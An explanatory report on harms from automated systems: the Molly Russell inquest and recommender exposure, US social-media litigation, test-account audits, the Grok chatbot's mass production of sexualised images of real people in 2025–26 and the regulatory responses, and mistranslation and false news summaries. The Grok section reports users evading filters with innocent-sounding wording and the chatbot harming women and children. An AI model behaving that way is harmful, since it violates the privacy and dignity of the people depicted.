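The measure that matters for a child is cumulative exposure, the amount of one kind of content she sees over a period. If she sees 700 posts in a week and a classifier puts 210 of them in a category for depression and self-harm, her exposure is 210 views, or 30% of the total. A company could set a threshold of, say, 10% for users under 18 and stop recommending such posts to anyone above it. This would sometimes restrict teenagers who were reading about recovery. The company would also hold a record that reveals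 a good deal about a child's state of mind, although a company that ranks posts by predicted interest already holds most of the data.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a schoolgirl from Harrow in north-west London, died in November 2017. The inquest took place in September 2022, after her family had spent years trying to obtain records of what she had seen online. *Molly's Inquest*, a record of the hearings by Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded, reports that she liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in the last six months of her life. Of these, 2,100 (13%, or between 11 and 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The Daily Telegraph's *A tragedy foretold* reports that there were only 12 days in those six months when she did not engage with any such posts.

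The other 87% of the content was ordinary. In *A family's battle against the tech giants*, the family's solicitor, Varney (2022), describes finding the dark posts, which had no warning screens, among others about celebrities, music, food and popular television. Anyone glancing at the account could easily have missed the problem.

The platforms recommended some of the material to Molly. Police who examined her phone told the inquest that Instagram's software had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which had sad or depressive content, according to Campaign Asia. Those 34 were 7% of the total, but each account could keep producing posts. If she had followed all 34 and each had posted once a day, her feed could have included 34 more such posts every day.

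Pinterest, a site where users collect images, also sent Molly Russell emails with headings such as "10 depression pins you might like", according to The National's *Molly Russell social media firms told to find moral compass* (2022). These emails are particularly clear evidence of automated promotion because they reached her without a search and named the topic in the heading. Leigh Day, the family's solicitors, recorded in *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that the family kept receiving social media emails promoting depressing content after she died.

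#### What nobody could measure

The figure of 2,100 is a minimum. Newsio's *The digital trail that sheds light on final months* (2022) reports that Instagram's servers still held data for only the last six months, and that the records covered posts Molly had interacted with, not everything she had viewed or searched for. Pinterest's records were better and included images she had only enlarged or paused on. Meta, Instagram's owner, handed over more than 1,200 further posts in August 2022, less than a month before the inquest began, and Varney says they included some of the most horrific videos the court saw. Nobody could therefore establish how much depressive material Instagram had shown her, the most important question about the feed.

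Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, admitted to the inquest that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, conceded that two of the posts shown to the inquest had broken Instagram's rules, and apologised for them. But when the coroner asked her about material that the family thought encouraged suicide or self-harm, she said it was safe. She argued that people should be able to express themselves and that such posts were often a cry for help.

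That is a good reason to let a distressed person post, but not to recommend the post to a depressed 14-year-old. Meta could have left such posts online without suggesting accounts that specialised in them.

#### The coroner's conclusion

The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, found that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of on-line content". According to his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, algorithms had at times led to "binge periods" of posts and videos, including some that Molly had not asked to see. He thought the material had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

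This finding is about contribution, not liability, and it covers everything harmful that Molly saw, including posts from accounts she followed and any she had searched for. Walker did not try to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the other material, and he could not have done so from Instagram's records. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist, told the inquest as an expert witness that the material would have made her feel more hopeless. His evidence supports the finding, but no expert could say whether she would have lived without the posts.

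### The companies' replies

On 13 October 2022 Walker sent his report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022) explains that recipients of such a report have 56 days to say what they will do or why they propose to do nothing. The report raised six concerns: adults and children were not separated, ages were not checked, content was not matched to age, algorithms supplied content together with adverts, parents could not see or control what a child viewed, and parents had no linked accounts. None of the six was about measuring a child's total exposure, although Walker's own phrase "binge periods" describes that problem well.

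Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) described an Instagram control for limiting sensitive recommendations. New users under 16 started on the strictest setting, while Instagram prompted existing teenage users to choose it. If teenagers dwelt on one kind of content in Explore, the tab for posts from accounts they did not follow, Instagram also showed them a notification encouraging them to switch to another topic. The notification directly addresses repeated viewing of one kind of content, but it leaves the decision to the child, and a depressed child may be the least likely to take the advice.

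Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) committed the company to developing and testing automated signals by the end of 2023 to limit depressive content for teenagers. For example, it might stop showing "more like this" prompts after a teenager had viewed an image that could be depressive. Removing the prompt would interrupt the path from one such image to the next. Pinterest also planned to pay for independent testing of its moderation of self-harm content. The letter describes only plans and contains no results.

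Twitter had not taken part in the inquest. Its *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) mostly listed existing safeguards, and argued that teenagers who share a platform with adults can receive supervision and support from them. Molly's experience is evidence against that, because she had turned to celebrities on Twitter for help and the coroner found little prospect of a reply. Her father, Ian Russell, called the companies' responses "underwhelming", according to BBC News' *Molly Russell*.

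### Anderson v. TikTok and US platform immunity

In the United States, a bereaved family that sues a platform must first get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that others provide. For years courts applied it to lawsuits about recommended posts because users had made the posts.

Nylah Anderson was 10 when TikTok's For You page, its personalised feed, showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", a stunt that can kill. She died after attempting it. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok's algorithm promoted such videos to children and that this led to Nylah's death. A district court dismissed the lawsuit under Section 230. In August 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision in part.

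The Third Circuit started from the rule that Section 230 gives companies immunity for other people's speech but not for their own. Earlier that summer, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about state laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own expressive activity when it compiles other people's posts into a curated feed. The Third Circuit reasoned that if such a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be its own speech under Section 230. It held that the recommendation to Nylah was "TikTok's own 'expressive activity,' and thus its first-party speech" (quoted by TeachPrivacy), so the immunity did not apply.

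According to Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024), the opinion contrasted the For You page, which TikTok curates for each user, with a video that Nylah might have found through search. The distinction fits the facts, since a 10-year-old who is shown a dangerous stunt without asking for it is in a different position from one who has looked it up. The distinction is less clear in general, because software also ranks search results, and search bars can suggest what to look for, as they did after the Southport murders.

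Lawyers disagree about the ruling. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) objects that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice, and notes that the challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. The title reflects a larger worry that the exception could leave very little of the immunity, because nearly every large platform ranks what it shows. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supports letting the claims about TikTok's algorithmic design go ahead but doubts the court's reasoning. That reasoning may also help the defendants later, because if a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects it.

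The age of the challenge matters less than Goldman suggests. Children could hear about it on a playground long before TikTok existed, but TikTok selects which children see it. TikTok's stronger argument is that nobody has yet proved that its recommendation caused Nylah's death. The Third Circuit sent the case back to the district court without deciding that question.

### The 2026 trials

Lawyers in Los Angeles found another way around Section 230, by suing over the platforms' design rather than the content they displayed. Kaley, a 20-year-old identified in court papers as K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Kaley said she had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from nine, and that compulsive use had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (an obsessive worry about her appearance). Her lawyers blamed endless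 feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications.

The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They had to decide whether Meta's and Google's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which it could be even if the harm had other causes.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that internal documents showed the company knew children under 13 were using its app, according to The News International's *'Addictive by design': Meta, YouTube found liable in historic verdict*. He said he wished Meta had improved sooner at identifying them. Testimony also suggested that Meta valued young users because they were likely to stay for years. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described extreme use as "problematic" rather than addictive. The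 documents are good evidence that Meta knew its age limit did not work, but they do not by themselves show that using the app made those children ill.

The companies had substantial arguments that they did not cause Kaley's problems. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That weakens the claim about endless scrolling on YouTube, although YouTube launched Shorts only in 2020, when Kaley had already used the site for about eight years.

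In March 2026 the jury found, though not unanimously, that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn users of risks to minors that the companies knew about. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports damages of $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

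The verdict covers one person and concerns how the apps kept her attention. Jurors had to ignore what she watched, so the verdict cannot settle whether recommending self-harm content injures children.

#### Other verdicts and settlements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken state law on child exploitation and ordered it to pay $375 million. Penalties in that case have since reached $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). A later $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico came from a separate case about data privacy.

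No second jury in Los Angeles has reached a verdict. The next plaintiff, R.K.C., settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then withdrew the remaining claims against Meta, which paid no settlement. The plaintiffs in the trial after that, teenagers S.J. and K.D.B., settled with all four companies. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Snap settled last, in early November 2026, after jury selection had begun. Lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027, and thousands of other lawsuits are pending.

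On 26 August 2026 Meta settled lawsuits over harm to teenagers with the attorneys general of almost every US state and territory. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the settlement at $17.1 billion, while Novak Jones gives a maximum of $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, which may protect more children than the money does. The size of the settlement shows how much risk Meta saw in continuing the trial, but the states' claims remain untested.

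### Audits with test accounts

Researchers who cannot see a company's logs can open their own accounts to see what the software recommends. They give each account a child's age, follow a fixed script for which posts to watch or like, and record how soon and how often harmful posts appear. The most informative design uses pairs of accounts that differ in only one factor, so any consistent difference between their feeds must come from that factor or chance.

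The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published such a test of TikTok in December 2022. It opened two accounts in each of four English-speaking countries, all with the age set to 13. One account in each pair had a username that suggested a wish to lose weight. Researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health, liked them, and recorded the first 30 minutes of recommendations. One account received a video about suicide within 2.6 minutes, and one received content about eating disorders within eight minutes. On average, a video about body image or mental health appeared every 39 seconds. The accounts with the weight-loss usernames received about 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others.

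TikTok fairly objected that the accounts did not behave like real people, since a script that likes every video on a topic behaves like an extreme user. In the earlier example, a girl who was twice as likely to finish depressive posts had a feed dominated by them within a week. If she were only 1.2 times as likely, it would take about three weeks, and she might lose interest or put down her phone first. Eight accounts is also a very small sample, and a campaign group decided what to count. The figure of one video every 39 seconds includes videos that no reasonable parent would object to, such as ones about recovery.

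The early results are harder to dismiss, because an account has little time to become unusual in 2.6 minutes. They show that TikTok's software could recommend a video about suicide to a new account with a stated age of 13, but not how many real children had the same experience or how it affected them.

### Average effects and severe ones

After the verdict in Los Angeles, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The company can cite surveys, which often find only a weak average relationship between the time teenagers spend on social media and how they feel. Part of that relationship probably reflects unhappy teenagers going online more. Bullying, illness and trouble at home can all cause distress on their own, and Molly Russell already had a depressive illness.

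These are good arguments against blaming feeds for a general decline in teenagers' mental health, but they are weaker as a defence of what a feed shows to a depressed child. Suppose that 98% of teenagers gain 0.1 points on a ten-point scale of wellbeing because they can talk to their friends, while 2% lose 3 points because their feeds fill up with self-harm content. The average would rise by about 0.04 points. From a survey, researchers would conclude that social media was harmless or slightly good for teenagers, even though 100,000 teenagers in a country with 5 million of them would be much worse off.

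Time spent is also a poor measure of exposure. If two girls each spend two hours a day on Instagram, one looking at football and the other at posts about hopelessness, a study that records only hours would record the same exposure for both.

Critics of the platforms can also misuse this argument, because a weak average effect can hide severe effects on a few people but is not evidence that those people exist. The inquest provides strong evidence of one such case, and obtaining even part of the data took five years and a court. To find out how common such cases are, a company could randomly select half of its teenage users, cap the share of depressive posts in their recommendations, and compare later signs of distress between the two halves among teenagers who had previously seen the most of these posts. No child would see more harmful material than they do now, and Meta has already changed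 the feeds of randomly chosen users for the study of political attitudes in 2020.

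## Sexualised images made by Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes Grok and belongs to the same corporate group as X.

### How a reply became a public image

Grok has its own account on X, @Grok, which takes requests in public threads. A user would reply to a photo with a request, and Grok would edit the photo and post the new version in the thread. Nobody at X Corp. or X.AI looked at it first. Grok also has an app, a website and a private chat window on X, where results stay private unless the user shares them. Anything @Grok makes in a public thread is public by default, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance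 with PIPEDA* (2026), a report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on whether the companies had followed Canada's privacy law. A request in a public thread therefore both created the edited picture and published it alongside the original, where the woman's friends and followers were likely to see it.

The companies could have checked the request, the source photo, the output and the rate of output. xAI told the commissioner that it already filtered requests and outputs, partly with classifiers that looked for key words such as "child". But if a user asks for a bikini under a child's photo, the wording doesn't show that the photo is of a child. The companies also said that "adversarial users" soon found innocent-sounding words that got past the safeguards.

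A check on the source photo could have estimated whether it showed a child or a real, identifiable adult and, if so, blocked any request to change that person's clothes. X also knew which account had posted each photo and could have let only that account request edits. Other users could still have saved the photo and posted it themselves, but that would have taken more effort and left a record.

A classifier could have compared each image with the original before @Grok posted it, and held back any edit that removed a real person's clothing. xAI used hash-matching against known abuse images, but that is of little use against newly generated ones.

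The rate of output was the easiest signal to detect. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. An alarm set at three times the normal volume would have detected this fourteenfold increase.

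A quick look at the images would have revealed the harm, though their volume alone could not. Outside estimates suggest that between 41% and 65% of the images Grok posted were sexualised, whereas real threats are rare in private chats. An employee who opened 100 of the images at random would have seen dozens of sexualised ones within minutes, and a sample of 1,000 would have included about five that appeared to sexualise children.

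### From the first warning to the first limits

Most of the dates below come from the companies' account to the Canadian commissioner. Conger and colleagues reported Musk's post.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | @Grok starts to generate images and, about a month later, to edit them |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves the face in the original photo more faithfully |
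| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to photos, including other users' photos |
| 28 December 2025 | X starts its crisis protocol |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI limits images from @Grok to paying users and says it has blocked sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people there |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI says it has extended the block to the other versions of Grok |

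The editing button mattered less to the surge than news accounts imply, and Musk's example was probably a bigger cause. @Grok's output averaged about 35,000 images a day over the nine days to 30 December, although the button was available for most of that time, and took off after Musk's post. The button sent users to the standalone Grok website, where they had to download the result or choose to post it, whereas @Grok had been editing photos in public threads since about April. News accounts often start with the button and date it to 29 December, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* does, and several date the restriction to paying users to 9 January.

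The companies knew about the problem before the surge. On 28 December @Grok posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised attire. Software writes the account's posts, so the apology does not prove that a person had reviewed the image. But the companies say they began investigating that day. They took more than ten days to introduce technical limits, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found insufficient and untimely. @Grok had run without image editing until the spring of 2025, so the companies could have acted sooner, without a better filter, by going back to that version while they worked on the safeguards.

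#### What the limits left open

Charging for the feature reduced the number of images, but Futurism reported on 9 January that paying users could still undress people on command. This conflicts with xAI's claim to have blocked such requests on @Grok the day before. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok.

Conger and colleagues found that after the limits of 14 January, @Grok ignored most requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that the block covered those versions too, and Ofcom also says xAI restricted them in January. Tests by outsiders are better evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards. CNA reports that Reuters later obtained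 sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit generated material still on the Grok platform.

X told the commissioner in March that its measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but it did not give the number before or after. xAI gave no figures for the standalone versions.

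### What the estimates measure

The most quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts: 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The group then scaled up each share to the whole period:

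12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 images on X. Counts vary from one random sample to another, and for something this rare the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, or about 10 for a count of 101. The 95% interval is about 81 to 121 sampled images, or 18,800 to 27,900 images on X, which is about 20% either way. The same calculation puts the total of 3.0 million within about 1%, because it rests on nearly 13,000 sampled images instead of 101.

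These margins assume that the group classified every image correctly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advises some caution because an AI tool identified the sexualised images. A spokesperson told South West Londoner, in *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that the sample was "manually reviewed". Both accounts can be true if people checked the images the software had flagged, but then they would have caught its false positives and not the images it missed.

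Mistakes about age greatly affect the smaller figure. If reviewers mistook 20 young-looking adults for children (one in every thousand images sampled), the estimate would be about 4,600 too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the researchers took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material and may have missed some of the worst images.

The Center's definition of "sexualised" is also broad, covering sexual positions and fluids as well as any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The Center did not examine the prompts, the original photos or whether anyone had consented, so its count includes a woman who asked to see herself in a swimsuit, an invented model in lingerie and a stranger whom Grok had undressed. Campaigners have nevertheless described all 3 million images as non-consensual, in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Labour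 MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents a central estimate as a minimum and a broad research category as a criminal one.

The New York Times estimate is lower, at a minimum of 1.8 million, or 41% of the 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January. Conger and colleagues ran two models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They counted only women, over a shorter period, and chose a conservative method. Sampling error is negligible with that many images. The gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from what each team counted, so averaging the two would be a mistake.

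AI Forensics, a non-profit organisation, analysed a separate collection of more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% is four times the Center's share for children, but it also counts images that were not sexualised and people who looked 18. By 13–14 January, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire had fallen to nearly 10%. In all three collections, a large part of Grok's output at the turn of the year was sexual or close to it.

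Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the images were edits of real people who had not agreed. On the cautious assumption that these made up one in 20 of the newspaper's 1.8 million, there would have been 90,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though a video is not equivalent to a still image.

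The companies could narrow the range because they hold the prompts and the original photos. Outsiders have to work from whatever data X lets them collect. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked research on such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued the Center in 2023 over its collection of X data. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The dispute and the Center's role as a campaign group are reasons to check its work carefully, but the newspaper's separate count supports its main finding.

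### The people in the images

Some of the women were actresses, musicians and influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X. Conger and colleagues report that on 5 January one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised image of herself and said she had not given permission. Indicator reports that Grok also accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini, and that it put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis.

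Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI-generated pornography, says Grok made sexualised images and an abusive video of her (*MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, Tech Times UK, 2026). Her lawyers got the images taken down. Her solicitor, Ravi Naik, said that nobody should have to hire a lawyer to get such images removed, and that most people shown in them could not easily afford one.

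One girl posted a selfie before school, and a user had Grok alter it to show her in a bikini. Engadget reports that the image was still on X on 15 January, along with 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample. After X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could often still view it. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement does not address the Center's finding, which covered sexualised images with or without nudity.

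The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists the risks as damage to reputation, psychological harm, loss of work and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). The list does not show that any particular woman suffered these harms, and no one has measured how many of the people depicted suffered each one. Causation is simpler here than for the feeds or the deaths of children, because a woman whose photo Grok undressed in public can show where the image came from without a statistical study. Without Grok, a user might have used another "nudifying" app, but that app would not have posted the result in the thread beneath her photo.

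### Users, providers and responsibility

X warned in January that people who prompt Grok for illegal content will face the same consequences as people who upload it, according to TechSpot. In the Canadian inquiry, both companies argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They said that when a user types a prompt, the user, not the company, collects and uses the personal information in the photo. They also said they never intended Grok to make such images.

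The argument that users are responsible for these images has some merit. The user picks the victim, writes the request and often knows that she would object. Some users worked hard to get around the filters, and X suspended accounts and reported some to the police. A company could hardly offer a general editing tool if it were liable for every misuse of it.

The companies, not the user, controlled how the editor was built, whether @Grok posted its edits in public, and how many images it could make in a day. They also collected the data in the course of business. The commissioner held them accountable for the results for these reasons. The January limits are further evidence of the companies' control, because the number of images fell sharply once they changed the settings, though users' intentions had presumably not changed.

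The misuse was also foreseeable. xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, and it acknowledged in its privacy assessment that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. In the same assessment, xAI still rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them at once. One safeguard was a limit on how many queries people could submit without logging in, so that xAI could trace and ban abusers. This is a sensible precaution against a few abusers, but it does little when thousands of people take part openly under their own accounts.

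xAI carried out no separate assessment of @Grok, on the grounds that the account processed no new data and merely offered another way to reach existing features. The commissioner accepted the point about data but replied that publishing an image to everyone in a thread affects privacy differently from showing it to one user. X's assessment covered an older image model, and the company updated it to include Grok Imagine only in March 2026. The new version cites the events of December as evidence that the incident protocol works. The commissioner disagreed, and it is hard to see how a protocol that allowed ten days of mass abuse could be proof of its own success.

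User reports were a poor substitute for these checks. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. That number excludes posts X found itself. People can only report images they have seen, and many of those pictured may not have used X. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, without mentioning the images.

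### The official inquiries

Canada has produced the most detailed official finding so far. On 11 June 2026, its privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. The commissioner cannot order them to do more, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledges in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

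#### The United Kingdom

Ofcom has stronger powers but has not reached a decision. It contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and to update the assessment before any significant change to the service. Platforms must also take appropriate steps to prevent users from seeing priority illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and must remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Separate duties cover privacy, risks to children and age checks for pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site.

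The duty to reassess risk before a change fits this case best because it applies before anyone is hurt. It also avoids the need to judge millions of images one by one, which would make any rule based on single incidents unworkable.

However, Ofcom explained in February that the Act generally does not cover images a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the service. Ofcom can therefore investigate an undressed photo that @Grok posts in a thread, but in this case it cannot investigate the creation of the same illegal image in the standalone app. Since 6 February it has been a crime in the UK to create or request such an image, but that law applies to the person who makes the request.

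In October 2026, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. Nine months is a long wait for a ruling, given that the images spread in nine days. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The investigation has already brought some changes. X fixed a fault that had let accounts without age checks see pornography, so Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content, complaints and reporting. SpaceXAI has also blocked UK users from making or viewing pornographic images in standalone Grok.

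The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. Asato's High Court claim, filed in June, also relies on data protection law, along with misuse of private information. She wants damages and a court order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her central allegation is that Grok's ability to make such images was a design choice rather than an accident or misuse. The court has not yet ruled on it.

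#### The European Union

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, and that X must also submit a special risk report on Grok. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not confirmed that claim by early December, when its investigation was still open.

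By then the EU had added a more direct rule. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok* reports that legislators wrote the ban in response to the Grok case. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one. Her criticism is fair for X, because the existing duty to assess risks already applied to a feature that publicly posted edited photos of strangers. But the ban also covers standalone apps, which have no feed and so fall outside the rules for very large platforms.

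## Automated summaries, translations, alerts and posts published without an editor

Grok undressed women in images at users' request. Automated systems also publish falsehoods that nobody requested when a model misstates an accurate source, and readers act on those errors.

These cases follow much the same path. Someone writes a headline, posts a greeting or speaks over a police radio. A model summarizes it, translates it or turns it into an alert, and the result appears under a name that readers trust or in a format that looks official. No editor compares it with the original, so catching errors is left to anyone who happens to know the facts, who may be the person harmed.

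### A greeting translated as a threat

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, which drew on a report in the newspaper Haaretz. Israeli police relied on the translation and arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

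*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and the mistake. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The bulldozer in the photo made things worse, because attackers had used bulldozers before and the officers interpreted the picture based on the false caption. They discovered the error only while interrogating the man, and released him after several hours.

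Accounts differ on how the software went wrong. Magid writes that the colloquial greeting differs from "hurt them" by one letter. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's transliteration was not a real word, though it could look like the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this explanation puzzling. In either case, the Hebrew phrase was fluent, so the officers could not tell from it that the software might have guessed.

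Facebook admitted the error and apologised to the man and his family. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager, said the company had taken steps to address "this particular issue" but did not describe them. Complaints seldom reveal such errors, because readers can't check the translation and the author has no reason to look at his own post in Hebrew. The police could have checked it much more easily by asking an Arabic speaker to read the short phrase before they arrested him.

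Police have reportedly made a similar mistake with newer software. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a review of additions to the AI Incident Database, lists an October 2025 case in which West Midlands Police in England relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The false intelligence contributed to a decision to ban away fans from a Maccabi Tel Aviv football match.

### False headlines under the BBC's logo

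Apple's notification summaries condensed the alerts on an iPhone into a line or two. In December 2024, some users received a summary, displayed with the BBC's logo, that falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the same feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested".

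The second example shows how shortening a headline can make it false, because the software dropped the word "warrant". A dropped word doesn't explain the errors in other summaries. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) mentions two that carried the BBC's logo, one announcing Luke Littler's victory in the world darts final before he had played it and another claiming that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

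The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had produced the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Press groups said this was not enough. In mid-January, about a month after the Mangione alert and after another false summary involving The Washington Post, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, describing the move as temporary. For other apps, it put the summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes, and let users disable them from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

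The documented harm is that people received false news about real individuals and had reason to blame the BBC for it. News coverage of the suspension does not mention any reader who acted on a false alert.

Willison understood that a small Apple model produced the summaries on the phone. This is good for privacy, but it would also mean Apple had no central log of the summaries displayed. The BBC could not see them either, so both would have depended on readers to notice a mistake and send someone a screenshot.

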